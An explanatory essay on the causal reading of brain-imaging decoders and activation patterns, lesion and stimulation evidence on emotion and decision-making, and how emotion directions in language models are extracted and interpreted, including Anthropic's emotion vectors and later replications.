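An activation pattern shows which brain regions vary with an emotion label, but a region can vary with the label without causing the emotion. The region may respond to the emotion or to the picture that set it off, or another process, such as alertness, may affect both the region and the emotion.

How much more a researcher can conclude depends on the label. If the label is a film clip that the experimenter chose at random, the activity in the pattern is an effect of the clip. If the label is people's ratings of their own fear, the activity is only a possible cause of the ratings. Researchers have to change a region's activity to find out whether doing so changes how someone feels. Brain regions that predict something well have sometimes turned out to matter little for it when researchers silenced them.

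### Causes and interventions

In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) define X as a cause of Y if setting X to different values from outside changes the distribution of Y. They write do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x. Setting a value is different from observing it, just as drying someone's palms is different from noticing that they are dry.

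A *causal graph* has an arrow from X to Y if X affects Y directly, which means by a route that does not pass through any other measured variable. A direct cause can therefore become an indirect one when researchers measure more regions. Most of the reasoning below needs only three small graphs:

- **Chain** (clip → region 1 → region 2). A frightening clip activates region 1, which activates region 2. Activity in region 2 is related to the clip, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the activity in region 1.
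- **Fork** (region 2 ← region 1 → fear rating). Region 1 affects both region 2 and the rating. Region 2 is related to the rating without affecting it, and the relation disappears among trials with the same activity in region 1.
- **Collider** (clip → voxel ← scanner drift). The clip and the drift are unrelated, but they become related once the voxel's reading is known. If the reading is high and the drift was low, the clip was probably the frightening one.

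The collider explains how a suppressor channel helps a decoder. Chains and forks cause a different problem because they produce the same pattern in the data. In both, the two outer variables are related until the middle one is known. Recordings alone therefore often cannot show whether a region causes an emotion or only shares a cause with it.

Encoding models and decoders each test for some of these traces. An encoding model tests whether a channel on its own is related to the label. A decoder tests whether a channel adds information about the label beyond what all the other channels provide. Weichwald and colleagues call a channel *relevant* to a model if it passes that model's test.

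An activation pattern is a kind of encoding model, so converting a linear decoder into one gives researchers both an encoding and a decoding model. Weichwald and colleagues point out that the causal rules then apply only if all the variables follow a joint normal distribution, because linear models detect only linear relations. For example, if a frightening clip makes a region's activity more erratic without changing its average, the region is an effect of the clip, but its pattern value is zero.

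### Stimulus labels and response labels

In a *stimulus-based* experiment, the label describes something that happens before the brain activity, such as which clip a person sees. In a *response-based* experiment, it describes something that happens afterwards, such as a fear rating.

Weichwald and colleagues start from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two variables are related, either one causes the other or something else causes both. Suppose that amygdala activity is related to which clip a person saw. The experimenter chose the clip at random, so nothing in the brain influenced the choice, and the clip must have affected the amygdala. Now suppose that amygdala activity is related to a fear rating. The rating came after the activity, so it did not cause it. But the amygdala may have influenced the rating, or another process may have influenced both.

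The table gives the full set of rules. A dash means that the researcher has not used that model.

| Relevant to encoding model? | Relevant to decoder? | Stimulus label | Response label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | Effect of the stimulus | Possible cause of the response |
| No | – | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| – | Yes | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| – | No | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | Effect, direct or indirect | Possible cause |
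| Yes | No | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Brain state context | Brain state context |
| No | No | Neither effect nor context | Neither cause nor context |

A feature's relevance to a decoder, whether linear or nonlinear, does not by itself show whether the stimulus affects that feature. The decoder can use a suppressor, which the stimulus does not affect, and can ignore an affected feature that is a noisy copy of another.

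Weichwald and colleagues call what a suppressor provides *brain state context*. A suppressor helps the decoder only if it affects one of the other channels or shares a cause with one. Other researchers have called such channels confounds. Weichwald and colleagues object that this name makes them sound like a nuisance, when they can be evidence of how one brain process influences another.

Of the emotion studies described earlier, the threat study by Fernandes and colleagues used a stimulus label, gun or harmless object. If the pictures appeared in random order, that classifier's activation pattern would support the causal claim that the pictures affected certain regions. It would not show that those regions make people feel threatened. Guns differ from harmless objects such as cameras in shape as well as in danger, and the experimenter randomises the pictures, not the threat. A region's response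 to the shape of a gun barrel would be an effect of the pictures even if the region had no part in fear.

Zhou and colleagues' fear signature and Chang and colleagues' negative-emotion signature are based on ratings, so the regions in their patterns are only possible causes of the emotion. One reason is that a picture can be a common cause of both brain activity and emotion. A photograph of a snarling dog may activate the visual cortex strongly because of its sharp contrasts and, by a separate route, frighten the viewer. Visual activity would then track the fear ratings without contributing to the fear. Researchers could control for this common cause by comparing trials on which people saw the same picture but reported different amounts of fear.

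That comparison would not rule out common causes inside the brain, and the fear itself may be one of them. Fear brings closer attention and a faster heartbeat, and regions that reflect only these effects would become active before the rating, but as a result of the fear.

Neither set of rules applies to some labels, such as a diagnosis, which researchers can't assign at random. The bipolar study trained a classifier to distinguish patients from healthy people. Differences between the two groups' brains could be causes of the illness, or effects of the illness or its treatment.

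### Three regions under each kind of label

Suppose an experimenter shows either a frightening clip (S = 1) or a neutral one (S = −1) at random and records three regions:

clip → region 1 → region 2

region 3 → region 1

Region 1 could be a visual area, region 2 an area that receives its signals, and region 3 an area whose activity varies with alertness. Suppose the activity in region 1 is the sum of S, the activity in region 3, and noise. The activity in region 2 is the activity in region 1 plus additional noise. The activity in region 3 and both sources of noise each have a variance of 1. The best linear decoder is half the activity in region 1 minus half the activity in region 3.

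| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern (region 1 = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Decoder weight | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Conclusion from both models | Effect of the clip | Indirect effect | Brain state context |

The pattern correctly identifies the two regions that the clip affects, and combining it with the decoder shows that the clip reaches region 2 only through another region. But the table doesn't show whether any region causes fear, because fear is not in the graph. Region 2 might produce the fear or store a memory of the clip.

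Now let the label be a fear rating, with the regions connected differently:

region 1 → region 2 → fear rating

region 2 → region 3

Region 1 has a variance of 1. Region 2 is region 1 plus noise. Region 3 and the rating are each region 2 plus their own noise. Each noise term also has a variance of 1.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern (region 2 = 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
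| Decoder weight | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average change in the rating if someone raises the activity by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Region 3 has twice the pattern value of region 1, but stimulating region 1 would raise the rating, while stimulating region 3 would not change it. Combining the models shows that neither region is a direct cause, but it cannot show that region 1 is an indirect cause and region 3 is not a cause at all.

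Leaving out a region makes this problem worse. If the researchers had not measured region 2, the best decoder would give regions 1 and 3 a weight of 0.5 each. Both regions would then be relevant to both models, although only region 1 is a cause.

Weichwald and colleagues find the same ambiguity in research on emotional memory. A review by Hamann cited a correlation between amygdala and hippocampus activity as evidence that the amygdala strengthens memory by acting on the hippocampus. If so, amygdala activity should be related to later memory, and the relation should disappear once hippocampal activity is taken into account. But both predictions would also hold if the hippocampus drove both the amygdala and memory. Confirming them would therefore show only that the amygdala is not a direct cause of memory.

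### The rules applied to EEG recordings

To illustrate the rules, Weichwald and colleagues used EEG to record the brain activity of 18 men while each practised 250 smooth reaching movements. Each trial began with a blank scene, which was the signal to rest. Two balls then appeared, marking the participant's arm and the target, as the signal to plan a movement but not to start it. The label was the instruction to rest or to plan, so the team treated the experiment as stimulus-based.

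They reduced the 120 EEG channels to six components with plausible sources in the brain and measured the strength of the 8–14 Hz rhythm in each component during rest and planning. They excluded one man because muscle activity had contaminated his recordings. For the other 17, they tested whether each component on its own was related to the instruction, and whether shuffling its values made a nonlinear classifier less accurate. The classifier was right 53% to 84% of the time, depending on the person.

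All six components were relevant to the encoding model, but only two were relevant to the decoder, one from the sensorimotor cortex and one from the visual cortex. By the rules, the instruction affected the other four only indirectly. These included sources in the anterior cingulate cortex and the precuneus, areas linked to attention. The instruction must have directly affected at least one of the sensorimotor and visual components, since otherwise it could not have affected any of the six. No component was relevant only to the decoder, so the experiment gave no example of brain state context.

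The result is plausible, because an instruction on a screen has to pass through the visual system, but the evidence for it is weaker than the rules imply. Rest came before planning on every trial, rather than in random order, so anything that builds up during a trial, such as anticipation, could also have made the two periods differ.

The claim about indirect effects also depends on non-significant test results. The team treated a component as irrelevant to the decoder if a test across all 17 men gave a p-value above 0.10. For the sixth component, which seems to come from below the cortex, the p-value was 0.126. Three of the men had individually significant results for this component, while chance alone would produce about one such result. Weichwald and colleagues acknowledge that more data or a more powerful test could change such conclusions.

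The rules also assume that causal effects do not cancel out exactly. In a house with a good thermostat, the heater works harder on cold days and the indoor temperature hardly changes. The heater's output is then almost unrelated to the indoor temperature, even though the heater warms the house. Weichwald and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely unless there is a particular reason for it to occur in nature. Systems that keep something stable may be an exception, and emotion regulation could be one such system. If a region damped fear whenever fear rose, its activity might be almost unrelated to people's ratings, and the rules would wrongly exclude it as a cause.

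Emotion researchers would struggle to apply the combined rules to whole-brain maps. Zhou and colleagues, for example, had far fewer images than voxels, too few to test whether one voxel adds information beyond all the others. Weichwald and colleagues suggest grouping voxels first, but warn that this can discard causally relevant information. Zhou and colleagues also trained separate decoders on small spheres of voxels, but this does not solve the problem. Each decoder tests whether one sphere is related to the label and ignores the rest of the brain, so it supports only the same causal conclusions as an encoding model.

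### Decision signals in monkeys

The clearest comparison between prediction and intervention comes from research on vision. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, trained two monkeys to judge which way a pattern was moving and answer by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). Activity in LIP rises or falls gradually as evidence for a choice builds up, so many researchers had thought LIP helps make the decision.

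For each neuron, the team calculated how well its activity predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus stayed the same. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT, so a map of decision signals would have highlighted LIP.

They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, and confirmed with electrodes that activity near the injection had stopped. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, even though the team did this in 21 sessions, compared with six for MT. Silencing LIP did affect behaviour in another task, where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets and chose the one on the affected side less often.

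Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP may receive feedback about a decision made in other areas. That would be a fork, with the decision affecting both LIP and the eye movement. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, also warn that such signals may come from higher areas. In a nearby parietal area, they found strong choice signals that they could not predict from the neurons' responses to the stimulus.

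Later experiments make it likely that LIP does have some influence. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue in four monkeys and looked closely at the first 100 trials. All four monkeys became less likely to choose the target on the side opposite the silenced area. This bias faded and was nearly gone after 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that other parts of the brain compensated for the loss, and that a brain area can help cause a behavior without being necessary for it.

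Katz and colleagues found no sign of compensation when they looked for it, but they may have silenced too little of LIP to produce the early bias. The larger inactivation biased the monkeys' choices towards one side but did not consistently reduce their sensitivity, so it does not show that the monkeys weigh the evidence about motion in LIP. Either way, the recordings were poor evidence of which areas the monkeys needed. The monkeys could soon manage without much of LIP, but silencing MT severely impaired their judgement, even though activity there barely predicted their choices.

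The answer also depends on when researchers measure the effect. Someone who wants to know what LIP normally does should look at the first 100 trials, but a surgeon deciding where to cut would care more about whether the loss is permanent.

### Feelings after damage to the insula

The insula appears in many brain maps of emotion, including the weight map and the activation pattern for fear. Some researchers proposed that it is necessary and sufficient for all human feelings. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, tested this idea in a patient who had lost the insula on both sides to herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. All aspects of the patient's feelings were intact. Damasio and colleagues suggest that basic feelings arise below the cortex, and that the cortex mainly connects them with processes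 such as decision-making and imagination.

*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) examines a similar question about the unpleasantness of pain. In imaging studies, a set of regions called the "pain matrix" becomes more active as pain increases, and researchers had linked two of them, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, to the suffering of pain. A patient known as Roger had lost 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and his entire amygdala to the same infection.

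The team put Roger's hand in water at 0 °C on four days. A curtain hid the water, and nobody told him whether it would be cold or warm. His ratings reached the top of the scale on three of the four days, and stayed near zero when the water was warm. He took his hand out of the cold water after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for a group of 29 healthy men.

The case is strong evidence that a person can suffer from pain without these regions, but weaker evidence of what the regions do in an undamaged brain. Roger fell ill at 28 and was 55 at the time of the study, so other regions could have taken over in the decades between. Feinstein and colleagues also describe six stroke patients with damage to the insula on one side who, soon after the stroke, could feel pain but did not react to it emotionally. The insula may matter for this reaction until the brain adapts. However, the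 damage often extended into neighbouring areas, and nobody has replicated the finding.

Because Roger's pain was, if anything, stronger than normal, Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the regions he is missing may help to regulate pain. This would explain why those regions are active when people are in pain. It would also make an activation pattern a misleading guide to the effects of an intervention, since a region that dampens pain could have a large positive value in a pattern for pain, yet removing it would make the pain worse.

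### Mood signals and stimulation

Some patients with epilepsy have electrodes in their brains for several days so that doctors can locate the source of their seizures. Researchers can use these electrodes to record from the brain and stimulate it directly. In *Mood variations decoded from multi-site intracranial human brain activity*, Sani, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a separate decoder for each of seven patients, who had reported their mood about a dozen times each. They first searched for a small set of regions that predicted mood best. The decoders predicted mood in all seven patients, mostly from limbic regions, which earlier imaging had linked to emotion. In *An Amygdala-Hippocampus Subnetwork that Encodes Variation in Human Mood*, Kirkby, Luongo and colleagues used similar recordings and found a network in the amygdala and hippocampus whose activity varied with people's reported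 mood.

Electrical stimulation improved mood at a different region, the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. Rao, Sellers and colleagues (2018), in *Direct electrical stimulation of lateral orbitofrontal cortex acutely improves mood*, applied current to the brains of 25 patients and asked how they felt. According to UCSF's *Brain Stimulation Relieves Depression Symptoms* (2018), the candidate regions included the amygdala, hippocampus, insula and cingulate cortex, and most of the sites had no effect on mood. Three minutes of current to the outer orbitofrontal cortex clearly improved mood in patients with moderate to severe depression, while patients with milder symptoms felt no different.

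This comparison is looser than the one in monkeys. Earlier studies had found the orbitofrontal cortex more active in severe depression, so it too varies with mood and might well appear in a pattern for low mood. And a site where a mild current has no effect could still influence mood in other circumstances. The studies do show that a decoder and a treatment need different evidence. In a companion article with the same title as the decoding study, the head of the laboratory calls learning how stimulation changes mood another, "equally critical" problem. The difference between patients with severe and mild symptoms also means that a region's effect on mood can depend on the state the person is already in.

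### What lesions and stimulation leave uncertain

An intervention in one region usually changes others. When Rao and colleagues stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex, activity changed across much of the brain and came to resemble the patients' natural activity during good moods. Some of those other regions may have produced the improvement in mood. Conversely, *Invasive brain mapping identifies personalized therapeutic neuromodulation targets*, a study of obsessive-compulsive disorder, found that orbitofrontal activity rose with the severity of symptoms and that stimulating sites deep in the brain reduced this activity.

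Silencing one region can also affect distant ones. Van Dromme, Premereur and colleagues silenced a small parietal area in macaques and found less activity in the inferotemporal cortex, which belongs to a different visual pathway (*Posterior Parietal Cortex Drives Inferotemporal Activations During Three-Dimensional Object Vision*, 2016). The animals also became worse at judging three-dimensional shape, and the loss of activity in either area could have contributed.

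If the effect travels forwards along a chain, the stimulated region is still an indirect cause. But electrical current can also travel backwards along nerve fibres, into regions that send signals to the stimulated one. The experimenter has then changed several variables at once, and the effect may not depend on the region under the electrode. Katz and colleagues raise this possibility about an earlier experiment in which stimulating LIP changed monkeys' decisions. Muscimol avoids part of the problem because it silences cell bodies but not the fibres that pass by them.

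Lesions and stimulation also test different things. If someone loses a feeling after damage to a region, the region was necessary for that feeling, at least in that brain at that time. If stimulating a region produces a feeling, the extra activity was sufficient, given everything else the brain was doing. A region can meet either condition without meeting the other.

*The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* points out that damage to one region can also be sufficient to cause a deficit even though damage elsewhere may cause the same deficit. In *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, Seghier and Price (2023) therefore recommend asking how much a lesion raises the probability of a symptom, taking into account the lesion's whole shape and how the symptom changes over time.

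Backup systems make single lesions especially hard to interpret. If either of two regions can produce fear on its own, damage to one would have no effect, and a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. According to *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, researchers have mostly tested one element at a time, both in classic lesion studies and with modern techniques. Roger's case is unusually informative because he lost several candidate regions at once, but the infection largely spared his brain stem and thalamus, which may be enough to produce the feeling of pain. Researchers cannot choose which regions a patient loses, but they can change any combination of activations in a language model and then restore the original values.

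## What kind of vector is an emotion direction in a language model?

Researchers compute the vectors they call "emotion directions" in quite different ways. Some are filters, some are activation patterns and some are neither, so a large value can mean different things in different vectors. The best-known set, which Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, consists of activation patterns with a partial correction for noise.

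### The common recipes

Suppose a researcher has a model's activations for some texts that express fear and some that don't. The researcher could train a logistic-regression probe on them and use its weights as the fear direction. These weights are a filter, so they can be large for a coordinate that carries no fear signal. Linear discriminant analysis also produces a filter.

Another option is the difference of means: the average activation for the frightened texts minus the average for the rest. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show that this is an activation pattern. Let the label t be +1 for frightened texts and −1 for the others. For each coordinate, find the slope of the line that best predicts its activation from the label:

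a = Cov(x, t) / Var(t)

With two classes, this works out at Δμ/2, half the difference between the averages, whatever share of the texts express fear.

A third option is the leading principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. Finding it requires no labels, so it tracks emotion only if emotion is what varies most. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, try to ensure this by using neutral sentences rewritten to express several emotions. Without such a design, the component can miss emotion entirely. For example, if one coordinate has a variance of 2, half of it due to fear, and an independent coordinate has a variance of 9, all of it due to topic, the leading component consists entirely of the topic coordinate. A filter and a pattern would both give that coordinate no weight.

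Researchers can also start from contrast pairs, such as a happy and a sad version of the same event, and find the leading component of the differences between them. Write m for the average difference and C for the covariance of the differences around that average. The leading component is the direction v, of length 1, that maximises

(v·m)² + vᵀCv

If all pairs differ in nearly the same way, C is small and v points along m, which is the activation pattern. If the pairs differ in many ways, v may instead point along the direction in which the differences vary most. Subtracting the average difference first, as principal component analysis normally does, removes m.

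| Recipe | Kind of vector |
|---|---|
| Weights of a logistic-regression probe | Filter |
| Weights from linear discriminant analysis | Filter |
| Difference of means | Activation pattern |
| Leading principal component | Neither, in general |
| Difference of means with neutral-text components removed | Between a pattern and a filter |

The average difference between positive and negative texts can be stable even when individual pairs vary a great deal. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to describe everyday events with a good and a bad outcome, each in eight styles, such as formal, casual and child-friendly. The study kept the 221 events that had a complete set of versions. In three models, the average difference between the good and bad versions barely changed when it was computed from new events, with a median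 cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98 to the original direction. But this direction typically accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference within a single pair, and part of the remainder depended on the style. A sentiment direction is therefore a statistical summary, like the brain signature of fear, and individual texts may not resemble it closely.

### Why large values do not identify "emotion neurons"

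Researchers often call the coordinates of a network's activations neurons. Some of the neurons with the largest weights in a fear probe may only help the probe cancel noise, so calling them all the model's "fear neurons" repeats the mistake of ranking brain regions by decoder weights.

Pahde and colleagues show the mistake in an image network. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-cancer dataset and computed two vectors for "timestamp" from the network's activations, the filter of a linear classifier and the activation pattern. They then checked which parts of the images affected the neurons with the largest values in each vector. The pattern's neurons responded mainly to the timestamp, while some of the filter's responded to other features.

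The team also knew the true direction, which emotion researchers don't. They found it by making pairs of images with and without the concept and measuring how the activations changed. They did this for the timestamps, for brightened X-rays of children's hands and for body parts of computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network they tested, the filter separated images with the concept from images without it better than the pattern did, but the pattern was closer to the true direction.

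The test somewhat favours patterns, because it defines the true direction as a difference between activations. But most people mean such a difference when they call a vector the direction of a concept.

The scale of a coordinate's activations also affects its value in a filter or pattern. If the activations in one coordinate became a thousand times larger, its weight in a filter without a penalty would become a thousand times smaller, and its value in the pattern a thousand times larger. Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling the activations before training brought the filters closer to the true direction, though the patterns were still closer. Patterns also call for caution, because their largest values may belong to coordinates that simply have large activations.

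Testing each neuron separately is safer. Reichman and colleagues measured how well each neuron alone distinguished one emotion from all the others. They counted a neuron as selective if a random text with that emotion ranked above a random text without it more than 90% of the time. They conclude that emotion is spread widely across neurons and layers. A suppressor would not pass the selectivity test, although a neuron that responds to a typical fear word might.

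### When the choice hardly matters

A filter and a pattern can also be almost the same vector. Linear discriminant analysis gives weights proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, which points in the same direction as the difference of means, Δμ, if the noise (with covariance Σ) is equally strong in every direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) illustrates a case where the two directions differ, using two long, slanted clouds of points. The clouds overlap heavily along the line between their averages, but a linear classifier that uses a different direction separates them fairly well.

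In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of vector for compassion and honesty. They had each model answer the same prompts under contrasting instructions, for example to be compassionate or dismissive, and averaged the activations over each answer. At every layer, they then computed the cosine similarity between the weights of a logistic-regression probe and the difference of means. The table shows this similarity, averaged over layers.

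| | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | 0.80 |

A cosine of 0.99 means an angle of about 8 degrees, and 0.80 means about 37 degrees. For comparison, the filter (1, 2) and the pattern (1, 0) in the earlier suppressor example have a cosine of 0.45.

Herbster and colleagues attribute the lower figure to overlap. Qwen's activations for honest and dishonest answers were harder to separate, so reducing the classifier's errors moved its weights away from the difference of means. The researchers suggest that logistic regression may be the better choice in such cases. That is reasonable for detecting dishonesty, but it is a poor reason to treat the weights as a description of how the model represents honesty, because training may have shifted them to cancel noise.

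The high figures for compassion may partly reflect the small training set of 50 prompts. With a ridge penalty, the weights of a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the training activations, with positive multipliers for one class and negative ones for the other. The difference of means is the same kind of sum, but with equal multipliers within each class. When the examples are few and easy to separate, logistic regression also tends to give examples in the same class similar multipliers. Its weights may then stay close to the difference of means, even when the activations contain noise that a classifier trained on more examples would cancel.

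The close agreement does not hold in general, since the 150 probes described earlier had much lower cosines. Researchers who publish an emotion direction can easily report the cosine, which takes one line of code to compute.

### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories per word on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in total. They ran the stories through the same model and recorded its activations at each layer. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each story from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then over all the stories.

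From each emotion's average, μₑ, they subtracted the average over all the emotions, μ̄:

vₑ = μₑ − μ̄

Because μ̄ includes the emotion itself, vₑ is 170/171 times the difference between that emotion's average and the average of the other 170. This makes it a difference of means, and so an activation pattern. The comparison is with other emotions rather than neutral text, so anything all emotional stories share cancels out. The "afraid" vector describes how stories about frightened characters differ from stories about characters who are angry, proud or bored.

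The design also controls for topic. If the frightened stories were mostly about forests and the proud ones about graduations, the vectors would partly encode forests and graduations. Every emotion has the same number of stories on each topic, so the effect of the assigned topic cancels out in the subtraction.

The researchers still found that things unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced the activations along these vectors. They therefore recorded the model's activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the leading principal components, enough to explain 50% of the variance. They removed these components from every emotion vector. If the columns of U are the components, the cleaned vector is

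ṽₑ = vₑ − UUᵀvₑ

### What the clean-up does to a pattern

The first suppressor example, in which channel 2 recorded only the disturbance in channel 1, shows what this step does. The activation pattern is (1, 0). In neutral text the signal would not vary, so both channels would rise and fall together with the disturbance, and the leading component would be proportional to (1, 1). Removing that component from the pattern gives

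(1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, −0.5)

This is the best decoder's filter, (1, −1), at half the size. The clean-up has turned a pattern into a filter, and channel 2, which carries no signal, now has a value equal in magnitude to channel 1's.

In a real model, the correction is only partial. Linear discriminant analysis divides the mean difference along each independent direction of noise by the variance of the noise in that direction, whereas the clean-up only deletes the few directions with the most variance in neutral text. The resulting vector should be better than the raw one at detecting emotion in a single text, but its individual coordinates are less safe to interpret. If the model expresses some of an emotion along a deleted direction, the vector also loses that part.

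Sofroniew and colleagues report that the clean-up reduced fluctuations from token to token, but that Anthropic's qualitative findings also held for the raw vectors. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, an open model without chat training, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In this replication, the clean-up removed 18% of the vectors' total squared length. The leading principal component of the 171 vectors ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and its correlation with people's pleasantness ratings was 0.68 for the raw vectors and 0.72 for the cleaned ones.

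It made a large difference in two small Qwen models. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for eight emotions from 7,417 Reddit comments, and neutral components from another 12,810. The first two rows of the table show the chance that a random comment with an emotion scored higher on that emotion's vector than a random comment with a different emotion, averaged over emotions and layers. The last two rows show how accurately a probe using only the eight emotion scores told positive tweets from negative ones.

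| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting emotions, raw vectors | 0.616 | 0.611 |
| Detecting emotions, cleaned vectors | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Classifying tweets, raw vectors | 88.7% | 90.7% |
| Classifying tweets, cleaned vectors | 88.0% | 90.1% |

At the layers Khan and colleagues chose for their main experiments, a single component accounted for over 99% of the variance in neutral text. Raw emotion scores in these models therefore consisted largely of this component, which had little to do with emotion. The raw vectors were poor detectors on their own, and removing the component improved them enormously. They already worked well as inputs to the tweet probe, and removing the component did not help there, probably because a probe with eight scores can cancel a shared component by subtracting some scores from others.

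### What else differs between the stories

A difference of means over enough stories averages out unrelated noise, but it keeps anything that regularly accompanies the emotion. A frightened character is likely to have a racing heart, to hide and to be alone at night, so the vector for "afraid" will include all of this.

The same thing happens in image networks. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) computed activation patterns for 40 attributes of celebrity photographs. The patterns for "beard" and "necktie" were similar because both are common in pictures of men. To correct this, they add a penalty that pushes the vectors for different concepts towards being perpendicular. They report that the adjusted vectors still separate images with and without each concept almost as well as before. That is weak evidence that the vectors still point in the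 right direction, since Pahde and colleagues had found that the vectors that separate best are not the ones closest to the true direction. The penalty also suits emotions poorly, because some emotions really are similar. In Hollowell's data, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.99, and making them perpendicular would destroy that similarity.

Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors probably retain some confounds from the stories, but they offer evidence that the vectors respond to more than wording. In one test, a user tells the model how many milligrams of Tylenol they took for back pain. When the researchers changed only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, the activations along the emotion vectors changed too. The vectors for the expected emotions also activated on messages that described a situation without naming the feeling, such as a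 break-in while the caller's phone is almost dead. These results are hard to explain if the vectors merely detect emotional vocabulary. They do not rule out a confound in meaning, since danger accompanies fear in both the Tylenol prompts and the stories.

Hollowell measured how much vocabulary alone can explain. A model first looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, which doesn't depend on word order or context. Hollowell applied the same method to these numbers. The resulting correlation with people's ratings of pleasantness was 0.48, compared with 0.72 at the layer used for the main analysis. For arousal, which runs from calm to excited, the figures were 0.18 and 0.67. A good part of the pleasantness information therefore comes from which words the stories contain. This is not purely a confound, because word choice is one of the ways a story expresses emotion, but it makes a neat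 arrangement of emotion vectors weak evidence of anything beyond vocabulary.

Hollowell also searched 47,274 ordinary documents for the passages that activated each vector most. The lists of top passages for sixteen fear-related vectors had 320 places in total, but the activations peaked on only 72 different tokens, and Hollowell likens the group to a single detector of racing hearts. The vectors for "desperate" and "surprised" both had a patent for a combustion engine among their top passages. Extreme cases like these exaggerate the problem, because even random directions peak on odd tokens. Most of the top passages fit the vector's emotion, and every vector was clearly more active on its own stories than on ordinary text.

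The replication recovered much the same arrangement of emotions as Anthropic's study. This is good evidence that the method gives similar results on a different company's model. It does not help rule out confounds in the stories, because the same model wrote both sets of stories. If Claude tends to give frightened characters racing hearts, both sets of vectors will reflect that.

Matched texts are a more direct defence, and Du and colleagues used them for sentiment. In one pair, both texts describe the same restaurant changing the same reservation time, but the customers have to wait in the negative version, so delay still accompanies negative sentiment. An experimenter can add a timestamp to a picture without changing any other pixels, but adding fear to a story requires changing what happens in it or how the author describes it.

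### Comparisons of extraction methods

Studies of open models have varied the extraction method in other ways, and small changes can alter the results considerably. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared two sources of activations for 20 emotions. In the generation method, the model writes ten stories for each emotion, and Jeong records the activations halfway through each story. In the comprehension method, the model reads three prepared passages for each emotion, and Jeong records the activations at the last token of each. Jeong scored the methods by the average cosine between the vectors for different emotions, with a lower value meaning better separation.

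Generation did better in all seven comparisons. In SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), the average cosine was 0.36 for generation and 0.67 for comprehension. The comprehension values were between 0.60 and 0.67 in every model, and Jeong suggests they reflect a fairly fixed capacity to understand text. Layer depth mattered even more. In SmolLM2, the average cosine was 0.96 a quarter of the way through the model, 0.36 in the middle and 0.93 at the end.

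The choice of baseline could also explain the high cosines. Jeong describes the method as an adaptation of Anthropic's, but Jeong's version subtracts the average for neutral text, whereas Anthropic subtracted the average over emotions. Subtracting the average of 20 vectors from each of them makes them add up to zero. If the resulting vectors have equal length, their average pairwise cosine must be −1/19, or about −0.05, in any model. Subtracting a neutral average leaves every vector with whatever all the emotional texts have in common, which raises the cosines. This may also be why Jeong found no model in which the vectors for opposite emotions, such as happy and sad, had a negative cosine.

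The average of only three neutral passages is also noisy. Even if the activations contained only independent noise, vectors made by subtracting that average from averages of three emotional passages would typically have a cosine of about 0.5 with each other, because they all subtract the same noisy baseline. The comprehension values are not far above that. The two methods also differed in the number of texts and the token position, so the comparison does not show that generation is the better source of emotion vectors.

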